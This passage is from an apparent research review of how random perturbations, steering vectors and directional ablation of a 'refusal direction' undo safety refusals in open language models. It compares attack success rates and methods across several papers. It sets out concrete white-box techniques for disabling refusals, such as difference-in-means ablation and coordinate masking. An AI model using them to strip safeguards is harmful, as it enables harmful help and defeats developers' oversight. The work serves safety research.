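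The law's implications for refusals are less clear. Forcing a model to produce an exact random token is much harder than switching it from refusing to complying. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries almost 16 bits, while the choice between refusing and complying carries one. Fort estimated that Pythia-70M needs about 22 controlled bits of input per bit of output, and each coordinate holds 16 bits, so the law taken literally implies that controlling this choice requires between one and two coordinates. That is close to the roughly three coordinates that the argument of Shamir and colleagues suggests, and it deserves the same suspicion, because the law has no term for magnitude and Fort's search set no limit on how far a coordinate could move.

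The law also assumes that targets are independent of each other, but refusals are not. Under the law, an attacker who wants a single perturbation to force one chosen token on each of 100 requests (n = 100) needs to control about four tokens' worth of activations, or some 2,100 coordinates. If the model refuses all 100 requests through the same internal signal, changing that signal could take a far smaller perturbation. Fort's experiments cannot settle this because they used small models without safety training, and they are now dated.

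### Random vectors at one layer

Fort computed each perturbation to produce a particular output. Gu and colleagues asked what happens when the perturbation is random. If random perturbations can undo refusals, an attacker needs no skill, and ordinary numerical noise becomes a worry too.

They used the first 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set, and went through 12 open models one layer at a time. At the chosen layer, they added a random vector to the activation before the model generated each token. With 432 layers across the 12 models, this produced 43,200 responses for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to judge. Write Aᵢ(l) = 1 if request i got a harmful answer when layer l was disturbed, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the two main measures are

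any-layer rate = (1/N) Σᵢ max over l of Aᵢ(l)

worst-layer rate = max over l of (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(l)

The any-layer rate counts a request as broken if changing the activations in at least one layer broke the refusal. The worst-layer rate uses only the layer where the most requests succeeded.

| Model | Any layer | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.45 |
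| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.41 |

When their activations were not perturbed, the two instruct models answered very few of these requests. Under the any-layer measure, they look almost as compliant as the versions without safety training. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness that ordinary tests don't detect.

An any-layer rate near 90 percent is possible even if most random disturbances fail, because each request gets one try per layer and only one has to succeed. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so if each try succeeded independently 7.6 percent of the time, at least one would succeed for 89 percent of requests. The layers tended to succeed on the same requests, so the true average success rate per try was probably higher than 7.6 percent.

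Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly called 5 percent of disturbed responses harmful, independently at each layer, the any-layer rate would be 76 percent for a 28-layer model that never complied. Gu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test responses, more than the two other judges they tried, but they do not report how many of its errors were false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the same problem in prompt attacks that generate many responses and keep any that the judge flags.

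The worst-layer rate is the better guide, though it too comes from choosing the layer where the most refusals broke after seeing the results. It also varies with the random seed. When Gu and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds, the rate was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65. They call this variation not substantial, which seems to understate it. These results suggest that a random vector at the worst layer undid between about two fifths and two thirds of that model's refusals, as scored by an imperfect judge.

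### How minor is a minor shift?

Gu and colleagues describe these disturbances as minor latent shifts. Their formula for scaling the random vector suggests otherwise. If δ is the random draw and h the activation, the vector they add is

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

where μ is the average of a vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation. The formula gives δ′ the same average and the same standard deviation as h. The squared length of any vector with d entries is d(μ² + σ²), so δ′ also has exactly the same length as h. Its relative length is 100 percent.

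In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. Adding it therefore makes the activation about 1.4 times as long and turns it by about 45 degrees, provided the entries of h average close to zero. The change is also fully dense, meaning it alters every coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 numbers per token at a single layer, or 204,800 over a 50-token answer, the length used to build the paper's benchmark.

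The random vector may change some coordinates proportionally more than the average suggests. If one coordinate of an activation is 640 and the rest are around 1, the standard deviation across its entries is about 10. The random vector then shifts a typical coordinate by ten times its usual value, even though the vector's relative length is still 100 percent.

Such a large push could weaken refusals without disrupting any specific safety mechanism. When the next layer rescales an activation that has become 1.4 times as long, the activation's original contents shrink to about 71 percent of their former strength, including whatever signal the model uses to refuse. This dilution alone might cause a refusal that barely clears its threshold to fail. Gu and colleagues did not separate the effect of dilution from damage to a specific safety mechanism, but direction clearly matters as well. When they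 chose the vector's direction deliberately instead of at random and kept its length the same, the worst-layer rate rose to 0.74 for the Qwen instruct model and 0.82 for the Llama one.

The scaling is meant to keep the text readable. The average perplexity of the Llama instruct model's responses was about 700 with scaling and over 600,000 without it. But the Llama model's undisturbed responses already scored 886, compared with 4 for the Qwen instruct model's, so the Llama figures are hard to interpret. Fluency is also a weaker check than ability. Gu and colleagues did run ability tests, but they used them to evaluate a training defence they propose, not to measure how much a model could still do under disturbance.

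### Smaller doses of noise

Liu and colleagues tested smaller random changes. They added noise to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling it to between 5 and 12 percent of the activations' normal spread, and measured both the model's ability and its refusals.

| Noise | Ability score | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 11% | 8% | 13% |
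| 5% | 0.65 | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| 8% | 0.61 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 26% | 37% | 32% |
| 12% | 0.52 | 23% | 63% | 56% |

The three measures agree fairly well up to 8 percent noise, then diverge. Between 10 and 12 percent noise, the success rate jumps from 37 to 63 percent under Llama Guard but falls slightly under the HarmBench classifier. Given what happened with the wrecked Qwen model, many of the extra successes under Llama Guard are probably degraded text rather than harmful help. If so, real compliance levelled off at around a quarter of requests.

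By then the model had also lost much of its ability. At 5 percent noise it kept about 96 percent of its original score, and the success rate rose by only three or four percentage points. At 10 percent noise it lost 16 percent of its score, which would exceed the 10 percent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for tampering, if that limit applied to these tests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was even steadier. At 15 percent noise its success rate on the HarmBench classifier rose from 30 to 34 percent, though its ability score fell from 0.68 to 0.57.

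These percentages are not directly comparable with the 100 percent in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. If noise enters at every layer, it accumulates, so 10 percent at each of 32 layers comes to about 57 percent in total. Even so, the two papers' results are consistent. Random disturbance does weaken refusals, but in these models they seem to weaken gradually, along with the model's other abilities.

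### Steering that breaks refusals by accident

Random vectors also serve as a baseline for steering, which people often use for harmless purposes such as changing a model's tone or style. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such steering weakens refusals as a side effect, using open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another standard test set.

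Korznikov and colleagues used some random steering vectors and took others from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. Many correspond to recognisable concepts, and adding one of these to the activations makes the model write more about that concept. They added each vector at one layer, at nearly every token of both the request and the answer. Like those of Gu and colleagues, the vectors were long, most of them between half and twice the average length of an activation at that layer.

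In the first version of the paper, random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to between 2 and 27 percent, depending on the model and the request. With vectors longer than the average activation, the rate averaged over 1,000 vectors and all 100 requests was 17 percent for Llama-3-8B and 10 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. A revised version lowers the 2 to 27 percent range to 1 to 13 percent. Stronger steering did not always raise the rate, because beyond some strength the answers became incoherent and the judge, as instructed, marked them as safe. When people checked 100 responses from Llama-3.1-8B that the judge had marked as harmful, they confirmed 94.

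Features broke slightly more refusals than random vectors, by 1 to 4 percentage points in the revised version. Of 1,000 features tested on Llama-3.1-8B, 817 broke at least one refusal, and a feature for "brand identity" was among the most effective. Random vectors with no meaning did nearly as well as features, so most of the effect probably comes from pushing hard in almost any direction, and only a little from a feature's concept.

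In the same model, 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke at least five of the 100 refusals, but this does not show that those 387 directions are especially dangerous. If every vector had the same 4 percent chance of breaking each refusal, independently of the others, about as many would break at least five by chance.

The effect carried over poorly from one request to another. The most effective feature broke 35 of the 100 refusals, and most broke far fewer. Korznikov and colleagues calculated how likely a feature that broke a request in one category, such as fraud, was to break a random request in another. This probability was often close to the ordinary success rate. The same held for random vectors. This poor transfer limits what a single accidental vector can do, but it makes accidents hard to screen for. A vector that breaks five requests in 100 has a 58 percent chance of passing a check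 on ten of them chosen at random. The paper adds that an attacker can combine such weak failures into a more general one.

Developers who steer a deployed model for ordinary reasons could run into the same problem. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, such as those meant to make a model use a fixed output format, also weakened refusals and made prompt attacks more successful.

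Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict which vectors will do this. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that prediction is possible, at least for vectors built by contrasting two kinds of answer. They steered six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy or openness. Without any prompt attack, steering usually changed success rates by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple prompt attacks, it raised them by up to 57 points or lowered them by up to 50, depending on the trait.

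Li and colleagues then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors pointing against that direction and less often with vectors pointing along it. Under one of the prompt attacks, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, while the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, had essentially no correlation. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction consistently reduced the vector's effect, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. Their judge also had a separate category for incomprehensible text, so broken answers are less likely to have inflated the result. The budget is less certain, because the paper describes the vector as added to the prompt's tokens in one passage and at all positions after the prompt in another.

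Korznikov and colleagues found no such link. Their 30 most damaging features were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a similarity of about ±0.016, so these features were hardly better aligned than chance.

The two results need not conflict, because the vectors were very different. Li and colleagues took theirs from contrasts between answers, and these often overlapped with the refusal direction, so they could push directly against it. The vectors that Korznikov and colleagues used were very long but barely overlapped with that direction, and they broke refusals on only scattered requests. Dilution could partly explain these scattered failures, because it would weaken every refusal a little and overturn only those already close to failing.

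## Is refusal carried by one direction or by many?

Li and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both compared their steering vectors with the refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi and colleagues argued that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. If they are right, removing the component along that direction from each activation disables refusals for almost any request. Researchers have since found many more directions that control refusal. The dispute is now mostly about whether these directions act through separate mechanisms or the same one.

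### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded its activations just after the end of the request, where the chat format marks the start of the model's turn, and took the difference in means:

r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic or length, and keeps what separates the two groups. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r, so they compared the candidates on further requests and kept one for each model. They then removed that direction with directional ablation, which subtracts the part of each activation that lies along r.

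Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and harmful requests averaged (5, 6) while harmless ones averaged (2, 2). Then r is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (4, 7) has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 along r̂. Removal subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r. Removal also moves both averages to (0.32, −0.24), so the groups no longer differ on average, though individual requests still differ along the perpendicular line. A real activation has thousands of perpendicular directions left, which is why the model can still understand a request and answer it.

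Adding r has the opposite effect. A harmless request at (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along r̂. Adding r moves it to (6, 5), with a component of 7.6, close to the harmful average of 7.8.

Removing r tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding r when the model is given harmless requests tests whether it is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues removed r at every layer and token, but added it at only one layer. They tested models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some developers had taught refusal by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation.

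Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and hardly any of 100 harmless ones. Removing r sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The models otherwise stayed largely intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse.

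The evidence that refusal depends on r is weaker for Llama-2 models. On 159 requests from HarmBench, removing r gave attack success rates of 78 to 84 percent in three Qwen models. In three Llama-2 models, the rates were 61 to 80 percent without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 4 to 23 percent with the default one. With that prompt, the Llama-2 models could still avoid most harmful answers without r. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further tests suggested that its content does not fully explain the gap.

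Arditi and colleagues call their paper more of an existence proof than a careful study of the best direction. They leave open what the direction represents, which could be refusal, harm or danger. Other directions might also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that a direction is unique.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it ends refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of directions that qualify. Each region is a cone:

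all vectors λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. When there are two, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction between its two edges affects refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. They suggest that larger models have room for more distinct directions because their residual streams are wider.

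Removing an optimised direction also had smaller side effects than removing the difference in means. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from components unrelated to refusal that averaging leaves in r.

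A cone is compatible with a single control, as a small example shows. Suppose later layers add up the components of h along two perpendicular directions and refuse when the score exceeds 5:

s = (h · b₁ + h · b₂) / √2

A harmful request with a component of 5 along each of b₁ and b₂ scores 7.1, and the model refuses. Removing either direction lowers the score to 3.5, so the model complies. Removing the diagonal between them lowers the score to 0, and removing any other direction in the quarter-plane leaves a score between 0 and 3.5.

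Adding a vector works the same way. A harmless request with a component of 2 along each direction scores 2.8. Adding a vector of length 4 along b₁ raises the score to 5.7, and a vector of the same length along any direction inside the cone raises it at least as much. Infinitely many directions therefore pass both tests, even though refusal in this example depends on only one score. This is possible because the signal is spread over several directions and refusal fails before the signal reaches zero.

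b₁ and b₂ may not carry separate signals even though they are perpendicular, because removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly the model expresses another at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect between the difference-in-means direction and an optimised direction perpendicular to it. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

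They then searched for directions that nearly met this condition with respect to the difference in means and to each other. They found several that undid more refusals than random directions did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together undid more refusals, and removing four or more undid more than removing the difference in means did. This is the paper's best evidence for several mechanisms, because removing one signal repeatedly should not keep adding to the effect.

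Wollschläger and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. They optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they generated by removing the difference-in-means direction, so the search may favour directions that imitate it. Optimisation in a space of thousands of dimensions can also find directions that work when someone intervenes on them but play little part in the model's normal behaviour. They tested for this using text alone and found that specially optimised prompts could suppress one of the independent directions too, so at least that one responds to input.

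Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training to refuse disguised harmful requests, then split the resulting change in its activations into perpendicular directions ordered by size. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to recognisable features of the request, such as role-play or a fictional setting, and some of them strengthened or weakened the largest direction. Pan and colleagues conclude that a direction built by contrasting two sets of requests is probably a blend of several features. Their method captures only what the extra training changed, so it could miss signals that the model already had.

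### Different reasons for refusing

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as lacking a needed ability or receiving an incomplete request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, unsupported tasks and questions that treat the model as human. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

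In Gemma, two directions from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so the differences between categories were not sampling noise. The safety categories grouped together, as did the categories for missing abilities and unclear requests.

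Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, almost every direction pushed both refusal rates close to 100 percent. Only Qwen's direction for incomplete requests failed altogether, leaving both rates near 50 percent. The researchers describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control knob, because refusals of harmful and harmless requests always increased together.

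Directions are hard to tell apart when refusal rates are near 100 percent, so weaker steering makes a better comparison. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 percent of harmful requests with all eleven directions, but its refusal rate for harmless requests ranged from 38 to 82 percent. The directions for missing abilities and unclear requests had the lowest rates, but came to resemble the safety directions when steering was stronger. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones is thus similar across categories, but some directions need much stronger steering than others to reach the same point.

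The choice of direction also affected how a model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as human, all its refusals cited its limits as an AI. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear. This pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

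Removing directions gave a different result from adding them. On a pooled set of requests that each model normally refused, removing one category's direction undid these shares of refusals:

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category's (range over eleven) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| One built from all eleven categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

A simple model could explain why adding any one of the directions works while removing one usually does not. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a common part and a part of its own, and that all these parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Steering along one of them pushes the activation along the common part at 71 percent of full strength, which may be enough to cause refusal, but removing it takes away only half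 of the common signal. Averaging all eleven directions shrinks each category's own part to an eleventh and leaves the common part whole, so removing the average takes away 92 percent of the common signal.

Ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which may exaggerate this common part. Subtracting the same average from ten unrelated groups can by itself produce similarities near 0.5, so some of what the directions share may indicate only that a request is unlike those in the pool. In the paper's analysis with sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's features for each category by how well they separated refused requests from answered ones. Nearly 900 of the top 1,000 were the same in all eleven categories, but the shared pool may have inflated this overlap too.

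The removal results also conflict with other evidence. Joad and colleagues write that removing a direction derived from safety requests made safety refusals collapse, but in their table, removing the direction from their main safety set undid only 2 to 14 percent of refusals in the pooled set, about two thirds of which came from safety categories. Arditi and colleagues had also found that removing such a direction was effective at reducing refusals in Llama-3-8B. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Joad and colleagues' steering results are more reliable than their removal results.

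### Recognising harm and refusing

A difference in means usually compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these two properties by looking at cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

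They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat format's closing marks. At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests lay closer to harmless ones that it answered. A difference in means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from activations after the request, which mainly reflect refusal.

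Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering does not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that the answer that sounds like a refusal meant the request was safe. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

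The result clearly shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents. A vector that only made negative words more likely would also leave "No" in place. That explanation would fit Zhao and colleagues' own interpretation that the refusal direction mostly carries a shallow signal about the reply.

They also found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did. One interpretation is that a model recognises different harms in different ways and passes the results to a more uniform refusal mechanism. A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. Some prompt attacks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training the models to comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

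Zhao and colleagues used that recognition to build a detector. It was right on 75 percent of the persuasive harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Someone with white-box access could switch off such a detector, so it is more useful for hosted models. *HARC* (2026), a later paper on safety training, also extracts separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at these two positions.

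### Redundancy across layers

Arditi and colleagues removed r at every layer because later layers can write a deleted signal back into the residual stream. A small replication from July 2026 tested how much refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the layer where the signal is clearest. Removing that layer's direction at every layer gave an attack success rate of 97 percent on 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also gave 97 percent, and doing the same but skipping the clearest layer gave 98 percent. Its conclusion was that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The replication covers only one model and identifies refusals by matching phrases.

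However, leaving one layer alone is a weak test of redundancy. Neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of this model have very similar refusal directions, so whatever survives at the untouched layer is mostly removed by the intervention at the next one. The result shows that an intervention can skip that layer. Showing that other layers carry a backup would require deleting the signal once and measuring how much of it later layers restore. Joad and colleagues cite more direct evidence of backups from other researchers, who found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed.

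Models also differ in how well a direction from one layer works at other layers. In informal tests on small models, removing a single direction made Qwen-1.8B-Chat comply with about 90 percent of harmful requests, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only about 21 percent. Removing four directions from neighbouring layers raised the Llama model's compliance to 36 percent. Wollschläger and colleagues, however, found no benefit from combining differences in means from several layers.

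Refusal can therefore have a single control and still involve many directions. In the models tested, separate signals seem to represent different reasons to refuse a request, pass through several layers, and combine into something close to one decision. Intervening near that decision requires only one direction, but intervening on the signals that feed into it may require several, depending on how far the combined signal is above the threshold for refusal.

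### How training could produce one direction

These experiments don't explain why training would concentrate refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes that the opening words of refusals are much of the reason. The paper studies OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an Allen Institute for AI model with about one billion parameters, 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream.

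When a developer fine-tunes a model on refusals, the loss for the first token is −log p(t), where t is the refusal's first token and p(t) is the probability that the model gives it. Each token k in the vocabulary has an output vector wₖ, which the model compares with its final activation to score that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is

g = (Σ p(k) wₖ) − wₜ

Training lowers the loss by moving the activation against the gradient g, towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activation towards the same vector for every harmful request, whether it concerns weapons or fraud. The pushes can still differ between requests because the average depends on the model's predictions.

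Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. If M is a matrix with one row for each request's push, then

stable rank of M = ‖M‖F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of all squared entries. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that any single direction can account for. Suppose four requests each have a push of length 1, and different openings push in perpendicular directions.

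| Requests pushed in each direction | Ordinary rank | Stable rank | Share removed with the best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 25% |

Ordinary rank counts every direction, however little it contributes, so it does not distinguish the second row from the third. Stable rank distinguishes them, and it predicts how much of the total someone can remove with one direction. Labunets proves that, for the first tokens themselves, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If 80 percent of refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25, however varied the other 20 percent are.

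Measurements in OLMo partly fit this account. Labunets compared how a small training step changes activations with how activations on harmful requests differ from the harmless average. Both sets of differences had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 requests. Training steps towards refusals moved activations one way along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way. At the middle layer used for removal, the main axis of the changes from training had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, but most of the refusal direction's squared length is perpendicular to that axis.

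Versions of OLMo from different stages of training show when the refusal direction appears. The base model hardly refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the test requests and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed much the same through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, although removing it undid more refusals in the later versions. The stages also differed in data and length, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors caused the change.

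In the most direct test, Labunets trained copies of OLMo to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal proportions. Labunets then compared the first saved version of each copy to refuse at least 60 percent of the questions. More varied first tokens raised the stable rank of the difference between refused and harmless requests, and removing a single direction undid fewer refusals.

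This links the geometry to the finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on an answer's first few tokens. If most of the training signal falls on those tokens, and refusals nearly always start the same way, most of the signal can push in one direction. A short list of stock openings would then help explain both why refusals depend so much on how an answer starts and why changing activations along one direction can remove them.

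The evidence comes from one small model, English text and a few dozen requests at a time. Labunets computed each refusal direction from the same requests used to test its removal, which favours the attacker and doesn't show whether removal works on new requests. Labunets also did not try removing several directions at once, the obvious attack if varied openings have spread out the refusal signal. The copies needed different amounts of training to reach the same refusal rate, and the effect of removal changed quickly during training, so part of the difference between them may come from how long each was trained.

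Refusal could be more or less concentrated in larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, so their refusal might be less concentrated than a one-billion-parameter model's. But Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from a 72-billion-parameter model with one direction. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and only the first token of the answer. Models such as gpt-oss, which reason before they reply, do not start their output with a refusal, and Labunets did not test whether their refusals are less concentrated.

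## How few residual-stream coordinates carry the refusal signal?

Refusal may depend on a single direction and still involve many coordinates, and two studies from 2026 got very different results when they measured how many. Siu and colleagues kept most of the effect of removing the refusal direction when they used about half of the residual stream's coordinates. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha kept most of a steering vector's effect with 4 to 15 percent of its coordinates, and in one case with nine out of 3,072.

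### Half of the coordinates

Siu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2. They first looked for the parts of each model that write the refusal direction into the residual stream. They found the layer where removing the direction worked best, and took every attention and MLP block before that layer as a candidate. Removing the direction from the outputs of only 28 to 48 percent of these blocks produced 88 to 101 percent as many harmful answers as removing it from the residual stream. Removing it from only the other blocks did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi. In Mistral and Qwen it still had some effect (about 18 and 35 percent), so part of their refusal signal comes from outside the selected set.

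They then limited the removal to the direction's largest coordinates, those that differ most between harmful and harmless requests. They used the smallest set that holds 95 percent of the direction's squared length, which was 51 to 54 percent of the stream's coordinates. Limiting the removal to these coordinates preserved 97 to 102 percent of the effect at a single layer, and 86 to 99 percent when combined with the reduced set of components. With about 10 percent of the coordinates, at most half of the effect remained.

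A direction chosen at random gives nearly the same percentages, so on their own they are weak evidence of a privileged basis. Siu and colleagues take them as a sign of one, in which refusal lies mostly along a subset of the stream's axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that the coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve. A few are large and many are close to zero, so the largest ones always hold most of the squared length.

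| Squared length to keep | Coordinates needed, random direction | Coordinates needed, refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 51–54% |
| 50% | 12% | about 10% |

The refusal directions differ from random ones in their largest coordinates. Each model's refusal direction has between one and eight coordinates so large that a random direction would have, on average, fewer than one of that size. This difference from chance involves far fewer than half of the stream's coordinates.

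### What the mask and the rotation tested

Directional ablation has two steps, measurement and subtraction, and a mask that keeps only some coordinates can apply to either. Siu and colleagues describe both versions. In their main formula, the mask limits which coordinates they measure, but they still subtract along the whole direction. In the protocol for their ability tests, they measure every coordinate and change only those the mask keeps, and they say they used this version throughout.

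An activation of (4, 2) has a component of 4.4 along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Masking the measurement to keep only the first coordinate gives 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and subtracting 3.2 times the direction leaves (1.44, 0.08), so both coordinates change. Masking the change instead subtracts 4.4 × 0.8 from the first coordinate and leaves (0.48, 2), so only this version is a sparse change. If the main formula describes what Siu and colleagues ran, they found how many coordinates are enough to estimate the refusal signal, but their intervention changed every coordinate.

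If the mask does limit the change, the share of the component that survives equals the share of the direction's squared length that the mask leaves out. In the example, the first coordinate holds 64 percent of the squared length, so 36 percent of the component survives. A mask that keeps 95 percent of the squared length leaves 5 percent of the component, even if the direction has no special relationship to the axes. The same arithmetic applies to a test in which Siu and colleagues used only the coordinates that the mask had left out. These make up nearly half of the stream but hold only 5 percent of the squared length, and removal with them achieved 1 to 14 percent of the full effect.

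Siu and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the direction's alignment with the coordinate axes matters. They rotated the refusal direction at random and kept the same number of its largest coordinates, but did not rotate the activations. The effect fell to between 1 and 11 percent. However, a random rotation in thousands of dimensions yields a direction nearly perpendicular to the original. Removing that new direction should fail to stop refusals even with all its coordinates kept, so the control mostly shows that the direction matters, which was already known.

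One could test the axes themselves by rotating the activations and the direction together, applying the mask in the new coordinates, and rotating everything back. The bell curve suggests that about 55 percent of the rotated coordinates would work roughly as well as 51 to 54 percent of the original ones.

The one practical difference was that the restricted removal did less damage to Phi-4-Mini's other abilities. Removing the direction from all upstream components lowered the model's score by 22 points on a knowledge test and 28 on a mathematics test, while the restricted removal lowered each score by two points or less. The restricted removal limited both the components and the coordinates, so the comparison can't show which restriction helped.

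### Nine coordinates out of 3,072

Cheng and colleagues added a vector to the activations or subtracted it from them, at one layer and at every token, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Subtracting it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In all three models they used the difference in means as the vector. For Gemma and Llama they also trained two other vectors, one to raise the probability of the desired answers and one to raise it relative to that of undesired answers.

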